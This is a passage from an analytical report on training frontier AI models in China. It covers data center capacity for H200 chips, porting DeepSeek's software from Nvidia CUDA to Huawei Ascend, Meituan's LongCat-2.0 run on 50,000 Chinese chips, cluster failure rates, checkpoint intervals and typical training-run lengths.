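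A remote site is less of a problem for training than for inference. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* argues that data centers in western China lack fiber and skilled workers, and that some run at only 20 to 30% of capacity. Poor connections slow down every answer to a distant user, but training data has to be sent to the site only once. At four bytes per token, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take up about 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about 13 hours. The shortage of staff is more serious, since a large cluster needs people on site to replace faulty parts.

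赛格大道 mentions a new data hall in western China with room for 100,000 Chinese chips and less than 20% of its racks in use. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the empty part would have about 120 megawatts, enough for some 90,000 H200s. This assumes the operator has already installed all the power and cooling equipment, which many operators add only as tenants arrive.

Tan and colleagues say their data contradict the view that Inner Mongolia's data centers are mostly empty. Everlyn and colleagues accept that vacancy is high nationally but also find a shortage of AI capacity. They explain that China's data center industry grew by serving many small customers, so much of the vacant space does not suit large AI clusters. This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it means most of the unused space would be of little use to a company with 100,000 H200s.

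### Room for 600,000 chips

China has more than 24 gigawatts of data centers, by Everlyn and colleagues' count, so the 780 megawatts for the Hong Kong stockpile would be only about 3% of that capacity. The most useful spare capacity is in large new halls that have few chips so far. VNET, another large landlord, has 330 megawatts that customers do not yet use, according to Sean. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that one VNET campus alone will grow from 221 to 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027.

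| Capacity | Power | H200s at 1.3 kW | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, not yet in use | 330 MW | 254,000 | Tenants may have ordered other chips |
| Galaxy, first phase | 120 MW | 92,000 | May already hold some servers |
| Horinger, Building 2 | 46 MW | 35,000 | Huawei plans to use its own chips |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 130,000 | H20s in use |
| Horinger, running now | 170 MW | 130,000 | Ascend chips in use |

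The first three rows could hold about 380,000 H200s without removing any chips, if the halls are as empty as they seem. Customers have probably signed contracts for most of this space, but that may not keep H200s out. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's data-center capacity, nearly all of it rented, and two large internet companies have reserved Galaxy. Such companies are also the likely buyers of H200s, so they could put Nvidia chips in halls they had intended for Huawei's.

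Housing 100,000 to 200,000 H200s on the mainland would therefore probably take a few months, mostly to install and test servers. With the full 600,000, the last chips might have to wait about a year for new buildings, even with enough electricity, unless their owners removed a lot of working chips from other halls.

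## DeepSeek's move from Nvidia's software to Huawei's

Once the servers are running, a lab still needs a training program that works on them. If the servers use Huawei's Ascend chips, a lab that has always used Nvidia's must first move its program from Nvidia's CUDA software to Huawei's CANN. This move, called a port, can take longer than installing the chips.

DeepSeek's port is one of the best documented. In 2025 the lab reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and gave up. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the lab was running a recent model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips for its users. But there is no public confirmation that it has pre-trained a whole model on them.

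### What CUDA and CANN contain

Developers write most of a training program in a framework such as PyTorch, where a few lines can describe a whole layer of a model. The framework passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip and does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN supply ready-made kernels, along with tools for writing new ones and finding faults.

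| Part | Purpose | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Writing new kernels | CUDA C++ | AscendC |
| Compiler | Turning code into chip instructions | NVCC | AscendC and graph compilers |
| Kernel library | Ready-made, hand-tuned operations | cuBLAS and others | ACLNN |
| Communication library | Exchanging data among chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Framework support | Running PyTorch programs | Part of PyTorch | torch_npu, an add-on |
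| Profiler | Measuring where the time goes | Nsight | msprof |

The communication libraries carry out collective operations such as all-reduce and all-to-all, so every chip in a training job depends on them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, explains that the add-on torch_npu matches each PyTorch operation with a CANN kernel. For inference, Ascend users need a separate version of vLLM, a popular program for running models. The developers of the Ascend version have rewritten large parts of the original, but it still lacks some features of the Nvidia version.

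Ascend chips also work with Huawei's own framework, MindSpore. *AcOrch* (2026) cites benchmarks in which the chips ran faster with MindSpore than with PyTorch. A lab that wants the best speed may therefore have to change its framework too, which adds work to the port.

Leading labs also replace many of the ready-made kernels with their own. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the lab stopped using Nvidia's cuBLAS for V4 because the library couldn't guarantee that a token gets exactly the same result wherever it sits in a batch. Kernels tuned for Nvidia chips are the hardest part of a lab's code to reuse on other chips, so the labs with the most efficient training programs may have the most to rewrite.

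### Porting a training program

With torch_npu, an ordinary PyTorch program may run on Ascend chips after small changes, but probably slowly. V4 would run as hundreds of small operations if DeepSeek relied on PyTorch alone. Each operation reads its input from memory and writes its result back, so the chip would spend much of its time moving data. DeepSeek therefore fused most of them into larger kernels. Moving to a new kind of chip means rewriting these kernels.

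The new kernels can't be line-by-line translations because Nvidia and Ascend chips have different arrangements of computing units and memories. An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices, with several levels of small memories beside it, and two units for simpler arithmetic on long rows of numbers. The Ascend 910B2 has 24 such cores, according to *ENEC* (2026). A fast kernel has to keep both kinds of unit busy and move data between them at the right moment. A kernel design that works well on Nvidia chips may leave half of an Ascend core idle.

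Number formats also complicate the port. DeepSeek trains its models largely in FP8, an 8-bit format that can represent both very small and fairly large numbers. The Ascend 910C has no built-in support for FP8 (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). For inference, DeepSeek has converted its models to INT8, which divides a fixed range into 256 evenly spaced values. INT8 is riskier for training, because the adjustments to the parameters vary widely in size and the smallest ones may round to zero. The alternative is 16-bit numbers, which require twice as much memory and network traffic. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series supports FP8.

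A chip that can store numbers in a format may not be able to calculate with them in that format. V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, keeps most of its experts' parameters in 4 bits. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes a port of the model to older AMD chips, which have to unpack these numbers during the calculation, and this unpacking became one of the main uses of computing time.

Next, engineers check that the ported program calculates correctly by feeding the same numbers to the old and new kernels and comparing the results. Small differences are normal, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. DeepSeek kept the order the same when it checked its newer V4 kernels against hand-written CUDA ones, so that it could require identical results. Engineers usually have to accept small differences when they compare results from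 two makers' chips.

A kernel can pass that test and still harm the model, since tiny errors may add up over thousands of steps. Engineers therefore train the same small model on both kinds of chip, with the same data and starting parameters, and compare the loss (the prediction error that training reduces). If the loss curves differ by more than they would between two ordinary runs, something is wrong. DeepSeek ran a similar test before V3, comparing 8-bit with 16-bit training. Comparing the two kinds of chip can take days or weeks and requires working chips of both kinds.

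The program then has to run fast on many chips. V4's engineers divided the experts into small groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while it exchanges tokens for the next. They estimate that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second in V4-Pro, the larger model. At its theoretical peak of 752 trillion FLOP per second, an Ascend 910C would need about 122 gigabytes per second, while an H200 working in 8 bits would need more than 320. Slower chips can therefore use slower links, provided that calculation and exchange overlap as intended.

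Some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together for days. A chip may occasionally return a wrong number, or the loss may jump. To make such faults easier to trace, DeepSeek made V4's training kernels deterministic, so the same input always gives exactly the same output. If engineers repeat a suspicious step and get a different answer, they know to look for a hardware fault or a software error. With ordinary kernels, the answer could differ just because the chip added the numbers in another order.

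### The failed attempt to train R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three anonymous people, reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Chinese authorities had encouraged the lab to use Huawei's chips after R1's success, according to *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model*, Tom's Hardware's summary of the report. The engineers struggled with unstable chips, slow links between them and the limits of Huawei's CANN software. Huawei sent a team to DeepSeek's data centers, but the lab never completed a fully successful training run on the Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

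SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) attributes the same story to three anonymous Reuters sources. Reuters was probably relaying the Financial Times, so the SiliconANGLE article adds little confirmation.

The two summaries differ on when the pressure began. SiliconANGLE says it began after the US banned the H20 in April 2025, but DeepSeek had planned to release R2 in May, and a few weeks would have been far too short to port the software and train the model. If the pressure began soon after R1's release in late January, as Tom's Hardware implies, DeepSeek had at most about seven months before the failure became public.

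The Ascend chips were not the only reported cause of R2's delay. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier report that a shortage of Nvidia chips had also held R2 up, and Liang was reportedly dissatisfied with the model itself. It is unclear whether the failed runs were pre-training or reinforcement learning.

The reported problems suggest that the hardware held up the port. Better kernels can partly make up for slow links, but they can't fix unstable chips. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called the difficulties "growing pains" and expected Huawei to overcome them in time.

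### The hardware behind V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. Hours later, Huawei said that its Ascend 950 supernodes fully supported the model and that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, as Baptista reported. Huawei did not specify which part. DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it used for training, according to Baptista and Wang.

The technical report mentions both companies' hardware in one place. DeepSeek validated the communication scheme that handles experts in small groups on Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good conventional programs for general inference. That result is about inference, so it doesn't show that either kind of chip trained the model.

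Even on a generous reading of Huawei's statement, in which Ascend chips did all of V4-Flash's pre-training and none of V4-Pro's, they would have done only about a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training compute. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, takes about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

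According to Cunningham, Huawei reported an MFU of about 30% for training its own Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips. At that MFU, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs could pre-train V4-Flash in two weeks to a month, depending on how often the chips failed.

There are better reasons to think that Nvidia chips did most of the training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, looks for signs of the chips in the models. A training program begins by filling the parameters with random numbers, and traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. The analysis searched for the hardware and settings that could reproduce those traces. The traces in V4-Flash matched Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, and a test on real Blackwell chips confirmed the match.

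This shows which chips generated the starting parameters, and a lab would normally start training on the same chips. But DeepSeek could have moved the job to other chips afterward, so the finding is evidence of training on Blackwell, not proof. It is also compatible with Huawei's statement, because Ascend chips could have done some of the post-training or a later part of pre-training.

Earlier reports based on anonymous sources suggest the same thing. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which had first been installed in data centers abroad, then were dismantled and shipped to China (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)). Two months later an unnamed US official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the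 government knew (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)).

DeepSeek's description of its training software also points to Nvidia chips. Its engineers gave each "SM" a separate memory buffer to make the calculation of parameter adjustments deterministic. SM stands for streaming multiprocessor, Nvidia's name for the cores of its chips. Chips calculate these adjustments only in training, so DeepSeek must at least have prepared to train V4 on Nvidia hardware.

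Several news reports claimed more than the evidence supports. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* claims that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain "entirely by training on domestic Ascend chips". Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) has a headline about a model "built on Chinese chips", although the article explains that Huawei's share of the training is unknown. Both may reflect confusion between running a model on Ascend chips and training it on them.

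### The claim about Zhipu's GLM-5

The same confusion had arisen two months earlier over GLM-5, a model by the Chinese lab Zhipu. On February 11, 2026, Reuters reported, citing the company, that Zhipu had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The awkward phrase refers to running the model, not training it. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, nonetheless cites Reuters for the claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend chips and with MindSpore. The Reuters article on the release contains neither claim.

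Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), has a chapter on seven Chinese chip makers, including Huawei, but it too deals with inference and does not cover training. In the example for Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers compressed the parameters to 4 or 8 bits so that the model would fit on one server. They also combined 13 small operations into one kernel and adapted two programs that serve the model to users.

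Training entirely on Ascend is also unlikely because Zhipu generated rollouts in FP8 during reinforcement learning, and the Ascend 910C does not support FP8. The newer 950 series probably came too late for a model released in February 2026, so at least this stage probably ran on other chips.

GLM-5 and V4 are poor evidence that leading labs had already stopped using Nvidia for pre-training, but they don't show that Chinese chips can't train large models. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training of the V4 models on Ascend.

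### New Nvidia chips and new Huawei chips

If 100,000 H200s reached a lab like DeepSeek, its engineers would have little code to port, since their H800 kernels also run on the H200. They would still have to adjust how they divide the work among chips, because the H200 has more memory and faster links. They could do most of that during the weeks of network testing.

With 100,000 Ascend chips, the delay depends on how much of the port the lab has already finished. Inference comes first in the port. Reuters reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to V4, so Huawei may have had about two months before the launch to get the model running. Making the software good enough for others to use took longer. According to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main kernel and communication libraries on September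 30. In December it released the complete program it uses to serve V4.1 Flash.

The next step is to train a whole model, which DeepSeek reportedly plans to do in 2027 with V5, using the Ascend 950 as the main training chip (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the plan to unnamed industry sources of STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial publication. But in September, DeepSeek reportedly had no plans to train on the 160,000 Ascend chips it wanted for Inner Mongolia. Either the plan has changed or V5 will use a different cluster.

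If V5 trains on Ascend chips in 2027, the move from Nvidia will have taken about two years from the first attempt. Much of that time went into other work, and Huawei also had to improve its chips, so two years is too high an estimate for the port alone. A lab that starts now can reuse DeepSeek's code and Huawei's experience. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents the December release as a way to spare other teams this work. But the code is for inference, so it will help less with training.

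Huawei's chips also vary more than Nvidia's. Shan and Patel found many versions of the Ascend 950 that differ in core count, memory and cache size, though some may exist only for testing. Huawei sorts its imperfect chips by computing power and memory, while Nvidia sorts only by computing power. If a large delivery contained several versions, engineers might have to tune the program for each and divide the work so that the weaker chips don't slow down the rest.

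### Would a return to Nvidia be slow?

Chinese labs have spent years adapting to Huawei's Ascend chips under political pressure, which could make it harder for them to use a sudden delivery of Nvidia H200s. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2028 or even 2027. By then, DeepSeek's newest kernels may exist only for Ascend chips, and its engineers may have less practice with Nvidia's.

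The models' design could be a greater obstacle. V3 sent each token to at most four servers, and V4 has already dropped that limit. A future model designed for Huawei's supernodes might send tokens among hundreds of chips at every layer. That would slow it down on H200s, where the fast links join only eight chips. The lab would then have to change the design and repeat some trial experiments, which could take months.

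So far the move seems unlikely to cause much delay. DeepSeek writes many of its kernels in TileLang, a programming language that now supports both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. It has also released a CUDA version of V4's communication scheme. Cunningham judges that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs, so their engineers have recent practice with them. Returning fully to Nvidia would probably take such a lab a few weeks of testing and tuning. A lab that had trained only on Chinese chips for several years would need longer, but it could hire people who know CUDA, which is widely used.

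### Can AI coding agents shorten a port?

Ben Bajarin, who runs the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters in February 2026 that AI coding tools were cutting the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks" (The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*). This is an analyst's impression of chips in general, but it is plausible for kernels because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right result and how fast it runs, usually on a single chip. An AI agent can therefore write a kernel, test it and try again hundreds of times without waiting for a person.

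Kernels are harder to write for Ascend chips than for Nvidia's, because there is less public code to learn from. The automatic tools were also immature in the summer of 2026. Triton is a language that lets programmers write kernels without managing every detail of the chip. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) left the Ascend version of Triton out of its speed comparison because its kernels were far slower than Huawei's own. The paper attributes this partly to the tool not accounting for Ascend's memory layout. DeepSeek's release of its Ascend kernels in September gave programmers and AI agents much better examples to work from.

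Agents can do less to speed up the later steps of a port. Comparing loss curves takes chip time, however quickly someone wrote the code. Engineers need 10,000 working chips to find faults that appear only at that scale, and an agent can read the error logs faster but can't replace a bad cable. Suppose a port takes eight months, with four for kernels, two for checking the loss and two for faults at scale. If agents cut the kernel work to one month, the port still takes five.

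By this reasoning, AI agents could save a lab months when it receives Ascend chips, but only days or weeks when it receives H200s, which need few new kernels. Labs would still be able to put Nvidia chips to use faster, but by a smaller margin than in 2025. The R2 attempt would probably have failed even with such agents, because the chips themselves were reportedly unstable.

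## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and the length of a training run

Once a lab has working software and a settled model design, it can start the final run. The largest publicly described run on Chinese chips is by Meituan, a food delivery company that also develops AI models. On June 30, 2026, Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had pre-trained on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The company has said only that pre-training lasted a little over a month, according to 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a Chinese news report.

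### A 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips

According to its Hugging Face page, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* is a mixture-of-experts model that activates about 48 billion parameters per token. It was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. The model also has a 135-billion-parameter table of short token sequences that often recur. The chips look up these entries instead of calculating them, so the table needs a lot of memory but little arithmetic.

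Meituan did not name its chip supplier. But Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, points out that Meituan mentioned using HCCL, Huawei's communication library, and 数智前线 reports that the cluster used Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan also said each chip had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs, with 64 GB, because the newer 910C has 128 GB.

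Meituan may still have used the 910C, which combines two 64 GB processors in one package. If Meituan counted the processors separately, "50,000 chips" would mean about 25,000 packages. Its chips sat in superpods (another word for supernodes) of up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, that makes 384 chips, the same number as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C.

Memory was the main bottleneck under either reading. During training, a cluster stores several numbers for each parameter, including a high-precision copy of the parameter and a record of recent adjustments. At a typical 10 to 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of LongCat-2.0 needs 16 to 26 terabytes. That fills 250 to 400 chips with 64 GB each, before they store any intermediate results. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering post, lists several ways the team saved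 memory, such as discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later, and moving data off a chip that was about to run out of space.

Meituan divided the work in six ways at once, including a new one just for the large table. Fast links connect the machines within each superpod, and a slower network connects the superpods. Meituan says this arrangement raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. Without it, a 33-day run would have taken about 43 days.

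The company also reports that it never had to roll the run back. A rollback means returning to an earlier checkpoint because the model has gone wrong, and losing the training done since. The term doesn't cover restarts after ordinary crashes, which the run almost certainly had. According to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), Meituan's team cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and improved MFU by a factor of 1.5. Cunningham attributes both improvements to Huawei. Neither account gives the starting figures, so they don't show how reliable or efficient the cluster became.

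The month of pre-training followed about three years of preparation. Meituan's team began adapting its software to domestic chips in 2023, starting with about a thousand, according to *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026). An industry source told 赵 that this early start was probably the main reason for Meituan's success. The speech technology company iFlytek also started in 2023 and needed a lot of help from Huawei. 数智前线 reports that, at the peak, more than a thousand engineers were working on iFlytek's software at its headquarters.

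Meituan is still working around the memory limit. In November 2026 it released LongCat-2.5, which has the same number of parameters as LongCat-2.0. *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源* (杨, 2026) describes new methods for training it on chips with less than 80 GB of memory.

### Estimating the duration

Cunningham estimates the length of the run with the formula from the first section. Six operations times 48 billion parameters times 35 trillion tokens comes to about 10^25 FLOP. Cunningham uses the 30% MFU that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra. The result is about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

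Productive time is the least certain input, and Cunningham considers a range of 40 to 75%. The 33 days are consistent with 75% if each chip has a theoretical speed of about 314 trillion FLOP per second, which is plausible for a 910B. With everything else unchanged, a lower percentage of productive time would make the run much longer.

| Productive time | Length of run | Accelerator-days | Average tokens per day |
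|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33 days | 1.7 million | 1.1 trillion |
| 60% | 41 days | 2.1 million | 0.85 trillion |
| 50% | 50 days | 2.5 million | 0.7 trillion |
| 40% | 62 days | 3.1 million | 0.6 trillion |

Meituan's own statements fit the top of the table best. 杨 reports a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens per day, so 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. That agrees with "a little over a month", whereas 62 days is too long. The company also mentions "millions of accelerator-days", which suggests at least two million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips, though it may have used the phrase loosely.

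A trillion tokens per day is about 21% of what 50,000 such chips could theoretically process. That is close to Cunningham's 30% MFU times 75% productive time, but also to 22% MFU times 95% productive time, so these figures can't separate the two factors. The second combination may be closer to the truth, because a "steady" rate normally excludes interruptions. If so, the run was long mainly because the chips worked inefficiently, rather than because they often failed.

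If the chips were 910Cs counted as two processors each, each processor would have a theoretical speed of about 376 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% MFU and 75% productive time, the run would have taken about 28 days.

LongCat-2.0 took almost exactly as much computation as the first section's example, in which 10,000 H100s finish a training run in 32 days. H200s are just as fast, so ByteDance or Tencent could have done the same training in about a month with one of the summer deliveries of 10,000. Meituan used more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham adds that independent benchmarks place LongCat-2.0 well below the leading models.

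### Failures in large clusters

Most chips and cables work for years without failing, but a cluster with tens of thousands of them has a failure every few hours or more often. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026) studies this problem on scientific supercomputers and measures the risk in node-hours, where a node is one server. If single servers cause most failures, a job on 2,000 nodes for one hour has the same risk as a job on 1,000 nodes for two hours.

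Meta published one of the most detailed records of such failures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days of pre-training its largest model on up to 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them, and GPU problems, including memory faults, caused more than half of all interruptions. Software handled all but three of the interruptions without significant manual work, and more than 90% of the training time was productive.

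Meta's log works out to about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour, and LongCat-2.0's 1.7 million accelerator-days would have included about 800 failures. The true number could be higher, since 赵's source describes domestic clusters as less stable, or lower, if methods for preventing failures have improved since 2024.

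A run of a given size has about the same number of failures on 10,000 chips as on 50,000, because it uses the same number of chip-hours. But on the larger cluster each failure stops five times as many chips, because they all wait for the stalled machine. A slow machine can waste more time than a broken one, since the job keeps running and engineers may not notice for hours.

A cluster doesn't always have to stop when a machine breaks. Several groups of chips each hold their own copy of the model, so the software can drop the affected group and continue with the others. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a system like this that lost tens of seconds per failure, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole job had to wait for a replacement. Meituan also says its software can add and remove chips during a run. According to Tabbit's summary, the software tests repaired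 links under load before using them again.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work that a cluster has to repeat after a restart, but it takes up time itself. Suppose that saving takes C minutes, failures are M minutes apart on average, and the cluster saves every t minutes. Saving then takes up about C/t of the time. A failure comes halfway between two checkpoints on average, so repeated work takes up about t/(2M). The total loss is smallest when

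t = √(2 × C × M)

This is the Young–Daly formula, named after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006. It assumes that saving takes much less time than the typical gap between failures.

On 50,000 chips that fail at Meta's rate, M is about 60 minutes. If the job pauses for one minute to save, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 60), or about 11 minutes. The more exact equation in Graziani and colleagues' paper gives about 10. The cluster then spends 9% of its time saving and 9% repeating work. If finding each fault and restarting takes six minutes, that uses another 10%.

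| Pause to save | Restart | Best interval | Time lost | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | 11 minutes | 28% | 72% |
| 3 seconds | 6 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 14% | 86% |
| 3 seconds | 1 minute | 2.4 minutes | 6% | 94% |

Pauses of a few seconds are realistic. The chips copy their data to the memory of the servers around them, then resume training while the servers write the data to storage in the background. BestHub's *How LongCat‑Flash Achieves Record Speed and Efficiency for a 560B MoE Model* gives a pause of two to four seconds for Meituan's 2025 model. The background writing may take longer than the 2.4 minutes in the table, so a lab may have to save less often. With a three-second pause and DeepSeek's interval of five minutes, saving and repeated work still take up only about 5% of the time, compared with 4% at the best interval.

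How a cluster stores its checkpoints matters more as the cluster grows. Graziani and colleagues consider jobs in which every server saves its own data. If all the servers write to one shared storage system, doubling the number of servers doubles the time to save and halves the time between failures. By the formula, the combined loss from saving and repeated work then doubles. If each server writes to its own storage, the time to save stays the same and the loss grows by only about 41%. The problem is smaller in AI training, because many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and only one copy has to be saved.

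### Productive time in recent runs

Large labs have reported high productive time since Meta published its log. ByteDance's *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) gives 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. Google reports that its chips were calculating 93.4% of the time during a Gemini 2.5 run. For Meituan's earlier model, LongCat-Flash, BestHub gives 98.48% "availability". That would mean about 11 hours of downtime over 30 days, though the availability figure may include time spent repeating work.

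The LongCat-Flash run is especially relevant because Meituan may have used similar chips for it. BestHub reports that the training program kept peak memory use below 60 GB, which would make sense on a 64 GB chip. If the same team reached 98% productive time in 2025, 40% seems unlikely for LongCat-2.0, even on more chips.

All these figures come from companies describing their own successful runs, and each company had run large clusters before. A lab that has just received 50,000 chips will probably do worse at first. Some chips and cables fail early, and the lab's software for finding faults has never run at that scale. If productive time is 60% instead of 95%, a five-week run takes about eight weeks.

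### Weeks to months, but not years

Most of the recent pre-training runs whose length is known took one to three months, even though the number of chips they used differed by a factor of about 50.

| Model | Chips | Tokens | Length of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 15.6 trillion | At least 78 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 14.8 trillion | 54 days |
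| Grok 3 (2025) | About 100,000 H100s | Undisclosed | Perhaps just over three months |
| LongCat-Flash (2025) | Undisclosed | Over 20 trillion | Within 30 days |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Over 50,000 Chinese chips | Over 35 trillion | A little over a month |

The Llama figure assumes that all 16,384 chips were in use throughout. The LongCat-Flash figure comes from Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). The leading American labs have not disclosed how long their 2026 runs lasted, so the table may leave out longer ones.

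*The Longest Training Run* (Epoch AI, 2022) explains why a developer wouldn't train one model for several years. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts a month later, it loses a month of computing, but it can use better chips and training methods for the rest of the run. If the run is very long, the lab gains more by waiting than it loses.

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the continuous annual growth rate of the useful work a lab can do per day of training. If this work doubles every year, g is 0.69, so no run should last longer than about 17 months. If it grows tenfold a year, the limit is about five months. Using its estimates of progress in chips and training methods at the time, Epoch AI concluded that runs would probably stay below 14 to 15 months. Accounting for growing budgets shortens the limit to a few months.

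The limit is different for a lab that receives a single large delivery of chips and expects no more, because waiting brings it only better training methods. If these improve threefold a year, the limit is about 11 months. Such a lab has more reason than an American competitor to keep a run going for half a year or longer. It can also adopt some improvements during the run by changing the data or settings at a checkpoint, which weakens the case for starting later.

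In practice, labs stop well before this limit. A long run delays the release, and some design mistakes show up only after months of computing. Other teams at the company also need the chips. Labs therefore tend to choose runs of one to three months and use any extra chips for a bigger model, so the wait for the final run changes little.

### A run the size of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese lab Moonshot, is an example of a model that requires a larger run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how much data it used, so Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat-2.0, and estimates that training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual formula gives slightly less, 2.2 × 10^25.

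Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete the run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. Finishing in 90 days would take about 27,000 chips, and finishing in 30 days would take about 81,000. In theory, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could complete the run in about five days.

The 49 days again fit 30% MFU and 75% productive time, if each chip is about half as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic. If productive time fell to 40%, the run would take 92 days. The top of the range, 146 days, would require two serious problems at once, with productive time at 40% and MFU at about 19%. The 950 series also supports 8-bit arithmetic, which might shorten the run, but DeepSeek's experience with V3 suggests that the gain would be well below the theoretical factor of two.

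The five days on GB300s mainly show relative speed. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 950DT. A lab that owned 50,000 GB300s would probably train a much larger model over one or two months. On 10,000 H200s, at 40% MFU and 90% productive time, Cunningham's compute total for K3 would take about 78 days. Even one of the small deliveries of summer 2026 was therefore enough to complete a run of this size in under three months.

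### The final run as a share of the work

Cunningham says the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. The rest goes into trial experiments, training on longer texts and post-training. The proportion is plausible for other labs too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only a minority of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went into the final runs of released models.

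If the final run of a K3-sized model uses a fifth of the project's total compute, the whole project needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would take about 245 days, or eight months, on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs at the speed implied by Cunningham's 49-day figure. Cunningham estimates that the project would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. The model would probably also have to suit the memory, network and software of Huawei's chips.

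A lab that has already settled its design through small experiments on older chips needs the new chips only for the final run and the work after it. Those experiments are harder to finish in advance if the planned model is far larger than anything the lab could test on its old chips, because some design choices that work in a small model fail in a large one.

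## Ant Group's Ling models and training on mixed chips

A lab that receives new chips usually keeps its old ones. ByteDance and Tencent already had large fleets when their 10,000 H200s arrived. If a lab could add its old chips to the final run, it could finish sooner or train a bigger model. But chips of different speeds and makes would then have to train the same model together.

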